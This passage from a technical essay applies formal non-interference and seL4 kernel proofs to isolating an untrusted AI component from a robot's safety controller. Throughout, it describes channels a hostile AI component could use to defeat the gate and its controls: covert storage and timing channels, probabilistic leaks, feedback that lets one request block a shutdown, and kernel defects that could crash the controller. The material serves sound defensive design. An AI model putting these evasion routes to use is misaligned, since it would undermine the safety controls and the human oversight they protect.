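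Weak step consistency doesn't apply to this pair of states because the gate's view of them differs. It concerns only states that agree on both x and m, and in those, pass puts the same value in x. The action write(n) sets m to n regardless of its previous value, and check changes nothing. All the conditions hold, so the machine satisfies the ipurge definition. If check read m directly, the proof would rightly fail, because output consistency fails if the controller's view is x alone, and local respect fails if the view also includes m.

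Haigh and Young, whose definition Rushby adopted, had published their own unwinding theorem for it. They kept ordinary step consistency and instead changed local respect to require that an action leave u's view unchanged whenever the action is "purgeable" with respect to u. But whether ipurge deletes an action depends on the actions that follow it, and their condition does not mention later actions. Their proof was only a sketch, so it did not clarify what they meant.

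Rushby tested the theorem on a machine much like the gate. Two domains each set a register, a third stores the sum of the two registers in x, and a fourth outputs x. The machine is secure, but the change to x depends on the two registers, which are outside the fourth domain's view. Adding them to that view makes the machine indistinguishable from an insecure one in which the fourth domain reads them directly. Rushby concluded that the theorem was probably either false or applicable to very few systems.

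Because of these failed attempts, he had a computer check his own theorem in early 1991, using a verification system called Ehdm. The check showed that the proof relied only on 14 definitions for the model itself, plus one definition and six axioms for supporting theories such as lists and sets. Using Ehdm also made it easier to recheck the proofs after a change. When someone pointed out that Haigh and Young's model treated outputs slightly differently, he altered the definitions and reran the proofs, and only one needed a small adjustment.

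This kind of computer check shows that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions are the right ones. Here, the ipurge definition still permitted the ordering leak between two gates.

The conditions rule out that leak, since van der Meyden showed that they imply TA-security and are complete for it. However, Eggert and colleagues point out that the necessary views may exist only for an expanded machine whose states also record history. They therefore developed other unwinding conditions that work on the original machine, and used them to check finite machines automatically. To show that a machine violates the ipurge definition, for instance, their algorithm needs to find only one reachable state and one action that ipurge would delete, followed by a sequence of actions after which some domain's observations depend on whether the deleted action happened. If the machine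 is insecure, the algorithm returns such an example, which is more useful to an engineer than a failed proof. *Noninterference Ipurge Unwinding*, a computer-checked proof in Isabelle, gives a condition for communicating processes that is also both necessary and sufficient, so any process that fails it is insecure.

### Who decides what the gate can see?

The person doing the proof chooses the views, and giving the gate a broad view can hide a leak. In the machine with the hidden count, a counter k records how many times the AI component has written, and `pass` copies k into a location y that the controller reads. The gate's code uses only m.

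The proof fails if the gate's view is m, because two states can agree on m, x and y but differ in k, and pass then puts different values in y. If the gate's view is instead declared to be m and k, every condition holds. Local respect allows write to change k because the AI component may influence the gate, and weak step consistency compares only states with the same k, in which pass puts the same value in y. The code is the same under both declarations, and the AI component can still send the controller any number.

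The theorem still holds, since this machine satisfies both the ipurge definition and TA-security, which let the gate pass on anything it was permitted to know. The error is in the declaration. Enlarging the controller's view is much less dangerous, because local respect fails as soon as the view includes something the AI component can change. The gate's view has no such check for anything that comes from the AI component. A reviewer should therefore ask for the gate's view first and compare it with what the gate's code reads.

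### From permissions to a proof

In a system with a permissions table, the table can supply the views. Let observe(u) be the set of storage locations that u may read and alter(u) the set it may change, and let contents(s, n) be the value of location n in state s. Two states look the same to u if they hold the same values in every location in observe(u). Rushby's three conditions on how actions use the table, which he calls the reference monitor assumptions, then take an exact form:

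- If same(dom(a), s, t), then output(s, a) = output(t, a).
- If same(dom(a), s, t), and a changes location n in s or in t, then contents(step(s, a), n) = contents(step(t, a), n).
- If a changes location n, then n is in alter(dom(a)).

The condition on new values applies only to locations that the action changes. Requiring every location to hold the same value in both states afterwards would be simpler, but too strict. If the AI component performs the action write in two states that differ in x, the values of x will still differ afterwards, because write does not change x.

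Rushby's access-control theorem adds one requirement on the table. If some location is in both alter(u) and observe(v), the policy must let u influence v. Together with the three assumptions, this makes the system secure under the ipurge definition. The proof derives each unwinding condition in turn:

- Output consistency is the same as the assumption about outputs.
- For local respect, suppose an action changes a location that v observes. The acting domain must have permission to alter that location, so the table requirement means that the policy lets it influence v. A domain that may not influence v therefore cannot change v's view.
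- For weak step consistency, consider any location u observes. If the action changes it in either state, the new values agree because the states looked the same to the acting domain. If the action changes it in neither state, the values agree because they did before.

On the robot, this reduces much of the design review to a search for shared locations. If the AI component can write to a location that the controller can read, the table is wrong, even if that location looks harmless.

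The theorem also assumes that the permissions table never changes. Real systems grant and revoke access while they run. Rushby points out that two of the operations Bell and LaPadula specified for doing this on Multics, an early time-sharing system, were known to leak information. Bell and LaPadula's model protected ordinary data but did not count the permissions table as data. If an AI component can ask for more memory or pass on its access rights, someone has to check each of those operations directly against the unwinding conditions.

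### Running a program twice

Unwinding suits machines that run indefinitely and take actions from several domains. For a single piece of code, such as one routine inside the controller, there are more direct methods. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure information flow by self composition*, gave the name self-composition to a method that joins a program to a renamed copy of itself. Suppose the variable proposal comes from the AI component and brake belongs to the controller, and that this routine should not depend on proposal at all:

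```
brake := 0
if proposal > 3 then brake := 1
```

The self-composed program repeats the code with fresh variables and ends with a comparison:

```
brake := 0
if proposal > 3 then brake := 1
brake' := 0
if proposal' > 3 then brake' := 1
assert brake = brake'
```

The two copies start with equal values in all the controller's variables, while proposal and proposal' may hold any values. If the assertion holds for all starting values, the AI component's value makes no difference to the result. Here it fails, for example when proposal is 2 and proposal' is 5. Combining the copies turns a question about two runs of one program into a question about one run of a longer program, which an ordinary program verifier can try to answer.

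Because self-composition follows the definition so closely, it accepts harmless programs that cruder methods reject. But the resulting proof is difficult, because no algorithm can settle the comparison for all programs and it isn't obvious how to combine results about separate parts into a result about the whole. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) applies the same idea to system designs written in TLA, a logic for describing how systems behave over time, and extends it to a larger class of hyperproperties.

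### Type systems

A security type system is much cheaper. It labels each variable High or Low and checks the text of the program line by line, without considering any runs. In the robot, High marks what the AI component can influence, and Low marks what the controller depends on. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, set out a small system of this kind. An expression counts as Low only if it contains no High variable, and the program may not assign a High expression to a Low variable. That rules out the direct flow in the first line below, but the second line needs another rule:

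```
brake := proposal
if proposal > 3 then brake := 1 else brake := 0
```

The second line assigns only constants, yet the final value of brake reveals whether proposal exceeds 3. The type system catches this by keeping a label for the current position in the program. Inside a branch or loop whose condition is High, the label is High, and the program may not assign to Low variables or produce Low output.

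These rules check each part separately, so they scale well, but they also reject safe programs. One that Barthe and colleagues use to make the point stores a secret in an output variable and then overwrites it with 0. In the robot's terms:

```
brake := proposal
brake := 0
```

Self-composition accepts the program because the final value is always 0, but the type system rejects it at the first line. Both methods reject a working gate because its output is supposed to depend on the AI component's proposal. A gate therefore needs an explicit exception, which someone has to justify separately.

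### Programs that never finish

Both methods, in the forms above, accept this routine:

```
while proposal > 3 do skip
brake := 1
```

The loop's body does nothing, so it assigns to no Low variable, and the type system accepts the loop. In the self-composed program, brake = 1 in both copies whenever a pair of runs reaches the assertion. But if the AI component sends a 5, the loop never ends and the controller never applies the brake.

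These methods prove termination-insensitive non-interference, which ignores differences in whether a program finishes. Researchers working on secrecy accepted this limitation deliberately, because forbidding every loop that depends on a secret would rule out too many useful programs, and many believed that the leak was at most one bit per run. Askarov and colleagues showed that the leak can be far larger if the program produces output as it runs. Their example program counts upwards from 0, prints each number, and enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret, so the last number printed is the secret. Information-flow tools such as Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner accept this program.

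They also proved that an attacker can do little better than this brute-force count. A program with the termination-insensitive property cannot reliably reveal a secret in time polynomial in the secret's length in bits, which keeps long secrets fairly safe. This result does not help a safety controller, because a single hang may cause an accident, however little information it leaks. A crash from running out of memory or from an uncaught error raises the same problem.

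One way to deal with non-termination is to prove separately that the protected code always finishes. Murray and colleagues take this approach in their kernel framework, which assumes an earlier proof that every system call terminates. The alternative is to include termination in the property itself, but Clarkson and Schneider show that no pair of finite runs can prove some violations of this stronger property. If one run has finished and the other seems stuck, the second might still finish on the next step with the same result. Requiring a response by a deadline avoids this problem, and a controller that responded after its deadline would be little use. A finite run can refute the claim that the controller responds within 1,000 steps, so the ordinary invariant method applies.

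## Does it matter that the AI is probabilistic?

The definitions and proofs so far describe a deterministic machine, in which the same history always leads to the same state. A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Whether this affects a proof depends on which part of the machine is random.

### When only the AI component is random

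Suppose that the AI component acts at random and everything else is deterministic. In the machine without a gate, let A be the full history up to some moment, which is random because the AI component's actions are. Let κ be the sequence of the controller's own actions, which is all that purging leaves of A. If the machine satisfies the basic definition, then for every controller action a,

output(run(s₀, A), a) = output(run(s₀, κ), a).

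The right-hand side does not include the AI component's actions, so the controller gets the same output for every value of A, whatever the distribution of A. If the controller bases its next action on earlier outputs, that action is also the same in every case, and the argument applies again at the next step.

The AI component may also adapt to what it observes. Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, define a strategy as a rule for choosing the next input from everything seen so far. The simplest strategy is a fixed list of inputs written in advance. Clark and Hunt proved that a deterministic program that is secure against all fixed lists is secure against all strategies. If an adaptive strategy caused a leak, the inputs it supplied during that run would also cause a leak as a fixed list. The result covers random strategies too, because we can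 treat the AI component as making all its random choices beforehand, after which its strategy is deterministic. Their model leaves out timing.

With a gate, the AI component influences the controller only through what the gate forwards. In the toy machine with a correct gate, the controller's outputs depend on the list V of values that the gate has copied into x. A model that nearly always proposes 3 makes a "stop" output likely, but for a given V, the AI component's other actions don't affect the controller.

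This argument doesn't depend on any property of the model, so the proof still holds if someone retrains the model, changes its prompt or replaces it with a more capable one behind the same interface. Test results don't carry over in this way because they describe one distribution of behaviour, which an attacker's prompt can change. Moon and Varshney's containment proofs use the same reasoning.

### When the rest of the machine is random

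A gate might choose proposals at random for closer inspection, and a scheduler might break ties with a coin flip. The basic definition then fails, because two runs with the same history can give different outputs by chance, and so even a harmless machine would not satisfy the equation.

Researchers first responded with possibilistic definitions, which ask what Low could observe and ignore how likely it is. Sutherland's nondeducibility (1986) requires that nothing Low observes rule out anything High might have done. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, writes this in terms of probabilities. If H is a possible sequence of High's inputs and L is a possible sequence of Low's inputs and outputs, then

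p(H | L) > 0.

For a deterministic system with one High user and one Low user, nondeducibility is equivalent to non-interference, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*. In general, though, nondeducibility is symmetric. Since p(H | L)·p(L) = p(L | H)·p(H), High's behaviour rules out some Low behaviour exactly when Low's behaviour rules out some High behaviour.

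Nondeducibility is poorly suited to a policy that lets the controller influence the AI component. In an example adapted from McLean, the controller picks a number, and the AI component has to reply with a different one. If the controller picked 4, it can deduce that the AI component did not reply with 4. This deduction counts as a violation under nondeducibility, although all the influence went from the controller to the AI component.

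McCullough's generalized non-interference is asymmetric. If we insert or delete some of High's inputs in any possible run, there must be another possible run with the changed inputs and the same Low inputs and outputs. High's outputs may differ, so the controller can send the AI component different commands.

### A gate that leaks 90% of the time

Suppose the controller inspects some of the robot's movements and skips others. The gate is supposed to decide by flipping a fair coin, sending 1 for "skip" and 0 for "inspect". The AI component has a bit b that should not affect the decision. Because of a fault, the gate sends b 90% of the time and the opposite bit 10% of the time.

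| AI component's bit | Probability of 0 (inspect) | Probability of 1 (skip) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

No entry in the table is zero, so each message is possible for each bit. The gate therefore satisfies both possibilistic definitions, but the AI component can raise the chance of a skipped inspection from 10% to 90%.

The leak is also large when measured as information. If the AI component chooses 0 and 1 equally often, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about b. After seeing the message, the observer's remaining uncertainty is

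−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Each use of the gate therefore leaks about 0.53 bits. If the AI component repeats its bit five times, a majority vote recovers it about 99% of the time.

Purdue University describes a cipher that combines a message with a random string. The cipher satisfies nondeducibility even if 99% of the string is zeros, in which case nearly all of the message passes unchanged. McLean describes a system that satisfies generalized non-interference even though it prints either an earlier High input or a random string of characters.

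### Comparing probabilities

Probabilistic non-interference requires Low's observations to have the same probabilities whatever High does. Gray (1992) developed a general model of probabilistic systems and gave two definitions of security for it. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, adapted the idea to programs that exchange inputs and outputs with users as they run. For the robot, let σ and τ be any two strategies for the AI component, let the controller's strategy be the same in both cases, and let o be any sequence of events the controller might observe. The definition requires

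P(o | σ) = P(o | τ).

The faulty gate fails because its probability of "skip" is 0.1 under one strategy and 0.9 under another. A gate that flips a fair coin passes because its probability of "skip" is the same under every strategy.

Once the system is probabilistic, the definition has to compare strategies for choosing inputs, because comparing only fixed lists of inputs can miss a leak. O'Neill and colleagues show this with an example from Wittbold and Johnson. A program flips a fair coin x, shows x to High, reads a bit y from High and sends Low the exclusive-or of x and y, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. For any y fixed in advance, Low receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. But High can send any bit z by waiting to see x and then choosing y to be the exclusive-or of x and z, so that Low always receives z. Clark and Hunt point out that the program becomes secure if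 it reads y before it shows x. For a robot, this means that a gate shouldn't log its random choices where the AI component can read them before acting.

A random AI component still needs no separate treatment. Its strategy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if each of these gives o the same probability, so does any weighted average. This argument assumes the machine's random choices are independent of the AI component's. If the AI component can predict the gate's random number generator, the definition does not cover its strategy.

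Comparing strategies also avoids mistaking correlation for influence. Suppose the controller writes each order to a log in the AI component's memory before carrying it out. The log then predicts the controller's behaviour perfectly, but changing the AI component's strategy does not change the probabilities of the controller's orders. McLean used a similar example, an audit file, to argue that a breach requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one.

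### A scheduler that flips coins

Randomness in a scheduler can turn a difference in running time into a difference in stored data. Volpano and Smith, in *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, give an example with two threads. Here the AI component sets x, and the controller reads y after both threads have finished:

```
thread 1:  if x = 1 then (skip; skip)
           y := 1

thread 2:  skip
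           y := 0
```

The command skip does nothing but takes one step. At each step, the scheduler flips a fair coin to decide which thread runs, and the thread that finishes last determines y. If x is 0, both threads need two steps, so y ends as 1 with probability 1/2. If x is 1, thread 1 needs four steps. It finishes first only if it gets at least four of the first five steps, which has probability 6/32, so y ends as 1 with probability 13/16. With more skips, y would almost always equal x at the end.

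Both values of y are possible in both cases, so the program satisfies a possibilistic definition. It also passes an earlier type system by the same researchers, since nothing inside the branch assigns to a Low variable. Volpano and Smith solved the problem by making every branch that depends on High data run as a single uninterruptible step, and proved that well-typed programs with this restriction satisfy probabilistic non-interference. The result does not cover an observer with a real clock, because the whole branch counts as one step in the model, however long it takes.

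These proofs need not calculate any probabilities. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a type system much like the one described earlier, with a ban on loops whose conditions depend on High data, enforces probabilistic non-interference in their language. The type system's rules don't use the probabilities of random choices.

### Fixing the coins in advance

A stricter approach suits a safety controller better. Suppose the initial state contains a list r of all the coin flips that the gate, scheduler and controller will use, and the AI component cannot change it. For any given r, the machine is deterministic, so the unwinding conditions apply. If the machine satisfies the basic definition for every r, the controller's observations depend only on r and the controller's own actions, so their probabilities are the same for every AI strategy. If the gate forwards proposals, the intransitive definition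 replaces the basic one for each r.

This condition covers even an AI component that has read r in advance. But it rejects some machines that satisfy probabilistic non-interference, such as the secure version of the exclusive-or program, where Low's output depends on High's bit once the coin is fixed. Rejecting them matters little for a safety controller. Masking a bit with noise is a way to keep a secret, and if the AI component can guess the noise, it can choose what the controller receives.

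High and Low also need separate lists of coin flips. O'Neill and colleagues give a program that discards one flip when High's input is 0, then uses the next flip to choose Low's output. If High and Low share a list, High's input determines which flip Low gets. With a list that starts 1, 0, Low's output is exactly High's input. They recommend separate streams of pseudorandom numbers for High and Low choices. On the robot, the AI component and the controller therefore shouldn't share a random number generator, because each number the AI component draws would change what the controller gets next.

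### Measuring the leak

Some leaks are too expensive to remove, and then one wants to know how large they are. Quantitative information flow measures the amount of information that reaches Low, usually as the drop in an observer's uncertainty about High's behaviour. The amount depends on how often High chooses each action. Since the threat model assumes nothing about the AI component, the relevant figure is the maximum over all its possible distributions, called the capacity. (For a permitted message, such as the toy gate's four possible values, the capacity is 2 bits.)

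If the faulty gate sends b correctly with probability q, its capacity is

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

| Gate sends b correctly | Capacity per use | Chance of "skip" when b is 0 | When b is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 10% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 1% | 99% |

The second row shows why bits are a poor measure of safety. With a leak of only 0.03 bits, the AI component can raise the chance of a skipped inspection from 40% to 60%.

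A better measure for the controller is the most that the AI component can change the probability of any event, which we can call δ. If an accident has probability p under one AI strategy, then it has probability at most p + δ under any other. These changes can add up. If each message can change the probability by at most δ, whatever has happened before, then n messages can change it by at most nδ. Even if δ is one in a billion, at a thousand messages per second the bound reaches 3.6% after ten hours.

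### Choices that a design leaves open

A design often leaves some choices to the programmer. For example, it may allow a request for memory to return any free block. Refinement makes such a design more definite, and an implementation is a correct refinement if it does only what the design allows.

A design can lose possibilistic security when a programmer implements it. In an example based on one from O'Neill and colleagues, a gate reads a bit from the AI component and sends the controller either 0 or 1, but the design doesn't say how to choose. Either message is possible whichever bit the gate reads, so the design is possibilistically secure. A programmer then writes a gate that sends the bit it read. This is a correct refinement, because the gate still sends only 0 or 1, but the AI component now controls the message completely. This can happen without malice. For example, if a design doesn't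 say which free address a memory allocator should return, a programmer might naturally choose the lowest, and the address then depends on how much memory other programs have taken.

Ordinary safety requirements don't have this problem. A rule that the arm must never exceed a certain speed forbids some runs, and refinement only removes runs, so it can't break the rule. A possibilistic definition instead requires certain runs to exist, as alternative explanations of what Low observes, and refinement may remove them. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, gives the extreme case. A system that can do anything is secure in the possibilistic sense, because every Low behaviour is compatible with every High behaviour. Every other system is a refinement of it, including one that copies High's input to Low.

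Clark and Hunt distinguish choices a designer has left open from random noise added on purpose. If the design specifies a fair coin, a programmer can't replace it with the AI component's bit without changing the probabilities. For choices without probabilities, O'Neill and colleagues require the program to be secure for every fixed list of choices. The gate that may send 0 or 1 passes this test, because with a fixed list its message doesn't depend on the AI component's bit. But the test covers only choices that could have been made before the program started. Someone still has to check that the finished code doesn't use High data to make those choices.

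The alternative is to leave no unresolved choice that Low could observe. Mullins's *Nondeterministic Admissible Interference* describes a definition of this kind, which treats High's actions as arbitrary choices and requires Low's view to remain deterministic. Refinement then resolves no choices that could affect Low. Murray and colleagues likewise excluded all nondeterminism visible to a domain so that their property for seL4 would still hold after refinement.

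### Connecting secure components

McCullough found that two components can each satisfy generalized non-interference but still form an insecure system when connected. McLean analyses McCullough's example of two services that answer every request High sends them. Low can send a cancel command. If a service has no unanswered requests when it deals with the command, it may report "nothing to cancel" or stay silent. If it has an unanswered request, it stays silent. Neither service alone reveals whether High has sent anything, because a service can stay silent even if High has sent nothing, and can report "nothing to cancel" after answering all of High's requests.

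Suppose each service's answers become the other's requests, and the first service passes the cancel command on to the second. A single request from High then circulates forever. If messages between the services take no time, one of them always has an unanswered request, so they can't both report "nothing to cancel". Two such reports therefore reveal that High has sent nothing.

McLean also shows that connecting two services can create a leak even if neither leaks on its own. Suppose each service, when separate, answers requests so quickly that none is ever waiting, and reports "nothing to cancel" half the time. High then has no effect on either service's reports. Once the services are connected, Low gets both reports 25% of the time if High is silent and never if High sends a request. McLean put this channel's capacity at about 0.17 bits per use, though his probabilities give 0.16. If a safety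 controller waited for both reports before shutting the robot down, the AI component could prevent the shutdown with a single request.

Feedback between components can break non-interference. McLean proved that generalized non-interference still holds when one component sends output to another and receives nothing back. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference composes without feedback, and gave a method of connecting components that preserves it with feedback. On the robot, a reviewer should therefore look for loops between trusted services, including loops created by retries and acknowledgements.

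If a design needs loops, its components can satisfy a stronger property. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents restrictiveness, which a system of connected components has if every component has it. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) lists two other properties that are preserved however components are connected, forward correctability and separability, and introduces a weaker one that is also preserved. Separability is the simplest, since it requires every possible High history to be compatible with every possible Low history. However, a system that satisfies it cannot let the controller send the AI component a stop command. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) relaxes separability to let Low influence High's outputs and proves that the resulting property is also preserved when components are connected.

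These stronger properties are still possibilistic, and Zakinthinos and Lee note that even a separable system may contain a probabilistic covert channel. Composing components that satisfy these properties therefore doesn't rule out a gate that leaks 90% of the time. There are also composition results for probabilistic properties. In *Probabilistic Noninterference*, Paulson announced computer-checked proofs by Popescu and Hölzl that, for some versions of probabilistic non-interference, a program built from secure pieces is itself secure. The proofs cover programs with several threads, where the scheduler gives each thread the same chance of running.

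## What has been proved about a real kernel?

The examples so far have had only a few registers and actions. On a real robot, the AI component and the safety controller run on an operating-system kernel, the software that has full control of the hardware and decides which memory every other program can access. A bug in the kernel could open the controller's memory to the AI component, however good the gate is. The seL4 kernel has some of the strongest proofs against such bugs.

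seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it provides only basic mechanisms and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. Heiser's overview *seL4* (2026) puts it at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. Size matters because the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification. The kernel already runs in drones and in mass-produced electric cars.

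### Capabilities, partitions and a fixed schedule

Programs on seL4 act through capabilities. A capability combines a reference to one object, such as a page of memory or a thread, with a set of rights over it, such as permission to read but not to write. Programs refer to capabilities by address and cannot forge them, because the kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory. Together, the capabilities correspond to the permissions table in Rushby's access-control theorem, except that programs can change them while the system runs.

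In *seL4* (2013), Murray and colleagues describe how to build separate partitions from these mechanisms. When the computer starts, the kernel gives one initial program authority over everything. This program creates the partitions, gives each one its capabilities, sets up the channels between them and then destroys itself. The proof of separation applies from that moment. Within its own partition, the AI component can still create threads, allocate memory or run a whole copy of Linux. It can't use up the kernel's memory, because a program must supply the memory for any new object it asks the kernel to create.

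Information can pass one way between partitions through a page of memory that one can write and the other can only read. It can also pass through a notification, a signal that a program sends without waiting for the receiver.

Each partition also needs a share of processor time. seL4's original scheduler ran threads by priority, which did not isolate them. Murray and colleagues added a scheduler that gives partitions fixed slots in a fixed order, and threads compete by priority only within their own partition's slot. A busy AI component therefore can't change which partition runs next. It can still overrun its slot by making a system call just before the end, because the kernel ignores interrupts during most of a call. Murray and colleagues left this timing channel open because the best fix depends on how much speed a system can give up.

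### From a specification to the C code

The proof of separation builds on a proof of functional correctness, which researchers completed in 2009. The earlier proof shows that the kernel's C code is a refinement of an abstract specification, a shorter mathematical description of what the kernel does.

A proof of integrity followed in 2011. It starts from an access-control policy, which records the rights that each partition has over itself and the others. Under the theorem, when the AI component executes an ordinary instruction or a system call, the machine's state changes only in ways the policy allows that component to change it. A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that no partition can gain rights beyond those in the policy. Together, the theorems cover runs of any length, so if the AI component has no rights over the controller's partition, nothing it does in its own slot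 changes the controller's code, data, saved registers or capabilities.

The 2013 information-flow theorem is a version of intransitive non-interference. Murray and colleagues proved it for the 4,970-line specification and used functional correctness to extend it to all 8,830 lines of C. This extension is valid because they first removed every choice in the specification whose outcome a partition could observe.

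### Why nonleakage replaced purging

Purging doesn't suit a kernel with a fixed schedule, because the AI component's slot occurs whether or not the component does anything. The scheduler tracks the slots and may influence every partition, so a definition that hid the number of slots from the controller would fail for a reason unrelated to the AI component's behaviour.

Murray and colleagues instead adapted von Oheimb's nonleakage, which keeps every slot and varies what the partitions contain. Take two states s and t that the machine can reach, and let it run for n steps from each. Using same and sources much as before, nonleakage requires for every partition p that

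if same(scheduler, s, t), and same(v, s, t) for every v in sources(n, s, p), then same(p, s′, t′),

where s′ and t′ are any states the machine can reach after those n steps. The set sources(n, s, p) contains the partitions whose influence can get to p in that time, which now depends on the order of the slots.

The AI component's program, weights and data are all in its partition, and the model assumes that the registers and memory a program can read determine what it does next. So s might contain a well-behaved AI component and t a hostile one. If the policy has no path from the AI component to the controller, the controller's partition has the same contents after n steps in both cases.

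With a gate, the order of the slots matters. Suppose the AI component sends notifications to the gate, the gate sends notifications to the controller, and each of the three has one slot per round. The AI component's contents may affect the controller by the end of the round if the order is AI component, gate, controller, but not if it is gate, AI component, controller, because the gate then can't forward the message until the next round.

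Murray and colleagues' method of deriving the policy from capabilities can also add an edge that designers didn't intend, because a partition that may read some of another partition's memory counts as observing all of it. Suppose the AI component sends notifications to the gate, and the controller reads the gate's results from a page in the gate's partition. The AI component can then change something the controller counts as observing, so the derived policy has an edge straight from the AI component to the controller, and the theorem no longer rules out direct influence. The edge disappears if the gate sends its results to the controller as notifications, or if the gate only reads proposals from the AI component's memory, so that the AI component has no right to change anything in the gate's partition.

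The proof uses unwinding, and local respect follows from the integrity theorem. Most of the new work concerned steps by partitions that may influence p. For these steps, Murray and colleagues had to show that whatever a system call reveals to a partition comes from state that the partition may observe.

### Which theorem protects the controller?

Integrity matters most for a safety controller. If the AI component can't change the controller's memory, saved registers or capabilities, it can't rewrite the controller's thresholds or stop its threads. The integrity theorem also relies on fewer assumptions than the information-flow theorem. *What the Proofs Assume*, from the seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, explains that the information-flow theorem assumes a hardware model that includes every relevant information channel. The Foundation knows that the actual model omits some. Integrity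 doesn't need this assumption, because a cache missing from the model may leak a secret or slow the controller down, but it doesn't let the AI component write to the controller's memory.

However, local respect is not enough, because the AI component's permitted changes may later affect the controller's own system calls. For example, seL4 destroys an object when a program deletes the last capability to it. Suppose the AI component and the controller both hold a capability to the same object. The AI component deletes its copy, which changes only its own store of capabilities, as integrity allows. When the controller later deletes its copy, the kernel destroys the object, which it would not have done if the AI component had kept its copy.

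Excluding such cases requires the information-flow theorem. People usually apply it to secrets, but it also restricts what can affect the controller at any later time.

### What the proof cost and what it found

The information-flow work took about 51 person-months over 21 months. About 2 of these were spent on the partition scheduler, about 26 on the information-flow proofs, and the other 23 on making the specification more deterministic. The final proof has 27,756 lines, not counting changes to earlier proofs.

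By comparison, the integrity proof had taken about 10 person-months. Proving functional correctness took about 25 person-years according to the 2013 paper, or 11 according to Heiser, who excludes the investment in reusable tools. Murray and colleagues estimate that proving information flow directly on the C code would have taken more than another 25 person-years, so the specification saved far more work than the 23 months spent on it.

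That part of the work also had a direct security purpose. In several places, the C code read data in kernel memory that the specification left out, and used it to make a choice that programs could observe. Each choice looked arbitrary in the specification but was a potential storage channel in the running kernel.

Object deletion surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. To handle it, Murray and colleagues had the initial program put a spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions in a container that no partition can reach, so that no partition can delete the last copy. They had to prove that this precaution was enough.

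A device normally interrupts the processor when it needs attention, but seL4 does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Murray and colleagues turned off every interrupt except the timer's, so programs must check their devices regularly instead.

The difficulty with synchronous messages was expected. The sender waits until the receiver takes the message, so it can observe whether the receiver is ready. Information therefore flows both ways, and the derived policy includes an edge in each direction. The proof shows that nothing leaks anywhere else. On the robot, a controller that sent its orders this way could wait forever if the AI component never accepted them.

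One of the hardest parts of the proof dealt with notifications, even though they are one-way. The kernel has to read the state of the receiving end to deliver a notification, so Murray and colleagues had to show that the sender sees the same result whatever that state is. The only changes these problems required to the C code were the new scheduler and a minor change to simplify the verification. Murray and colleagues handled the rest with rules about how to set up the system.

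### Bugs in the assumptions

The proofs assume that the hardware works as its model describes and that the unproved kernel code in the trusted base is correct. The seL4 Foundation lists this code as about 340 lines of assembly on Arm processors, 1,200 lines that run at startup, and the code that manages the processor's caches and address-translation hardware.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In that time, developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the code that the proofs assume is correct.

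The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes two defects that show how much this can matter. On 32-bit Arm processors, a program could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer mapped. This affected every earlier version, including the verified configurations, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance is correct. The standard frameworks for building systems on seL4 don't give components the capabilities needed to trigger this crash. But an AI component with free memory to manage, which the information-flow proof permits, could have created those capabilities and crashed both the kernel and the controller.

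The other defect affected virtual machines on Arm. When the kernel switched between them, it failed to save and restore a register. The operating system in one virtual machine could time a write precisely enough to overwrite another virtual machine's value before that machine read it back. This is direct interference, and it happened in configurations whose C code was correct.

A later release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of the code that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic, the AI company, with reporting several of the issues. The proofs had greatly reduced the amount of code that needed such an audit, but had not eliminated it.

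### Does an AI workload fit the other assumptions?

Because of the spare capabilities, no partition can destroy a channel while the system runs. If the robot needs to cut off the AI component's proposals after an emergency stop, the gate has to refuse to forward them, and the capability behind the channel remains in place.

The ban on device interrupts mainly affects the controller. Suppose the AI component has 9 milliseconds of every 10. If an obstacle sensor sends a signal just after the controller's slot ends, the controller can't respond for 9 milliseconds. Shorter slots would reduce the delay, but the processor would spend more time switching between partitions.

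seL4 also has a newer scheduling system for real-time work, called MCS, for "mixed-criticality systems". It can limit a program to a strict budget, such as 2 microseconds in every 10, so an urgent controller need not wait for a fixed slot. Proofcraft (2026), a company that verifies seL4, completed a functional-correctness proof of this version for RISC-V processors in June 2026. The integrity and information-flow theorems don't yet cover it, so a designer has to choose between better timing and the stronger separation proofs.

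The assumption of a single processor core is harder to accept, because AI workloads usually rely on parallel computation. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) qualifies the description of seL4 as the world's most highly assured kernel with the footnote "only when running on a single core". The proofs cover only system calls that run one at a time, but with two cores, the AI component could make a call while one from the controller is still in progress.

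The planned solution is a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multikernel proofs to be completed in the third quarter of 2028. Performance is also a reason for this design. The existing multicore version uses one lock for the whole kernel, which can add about 50% overhead to critical operations, according to a presentation in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026).

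### Devices that write to memory directly

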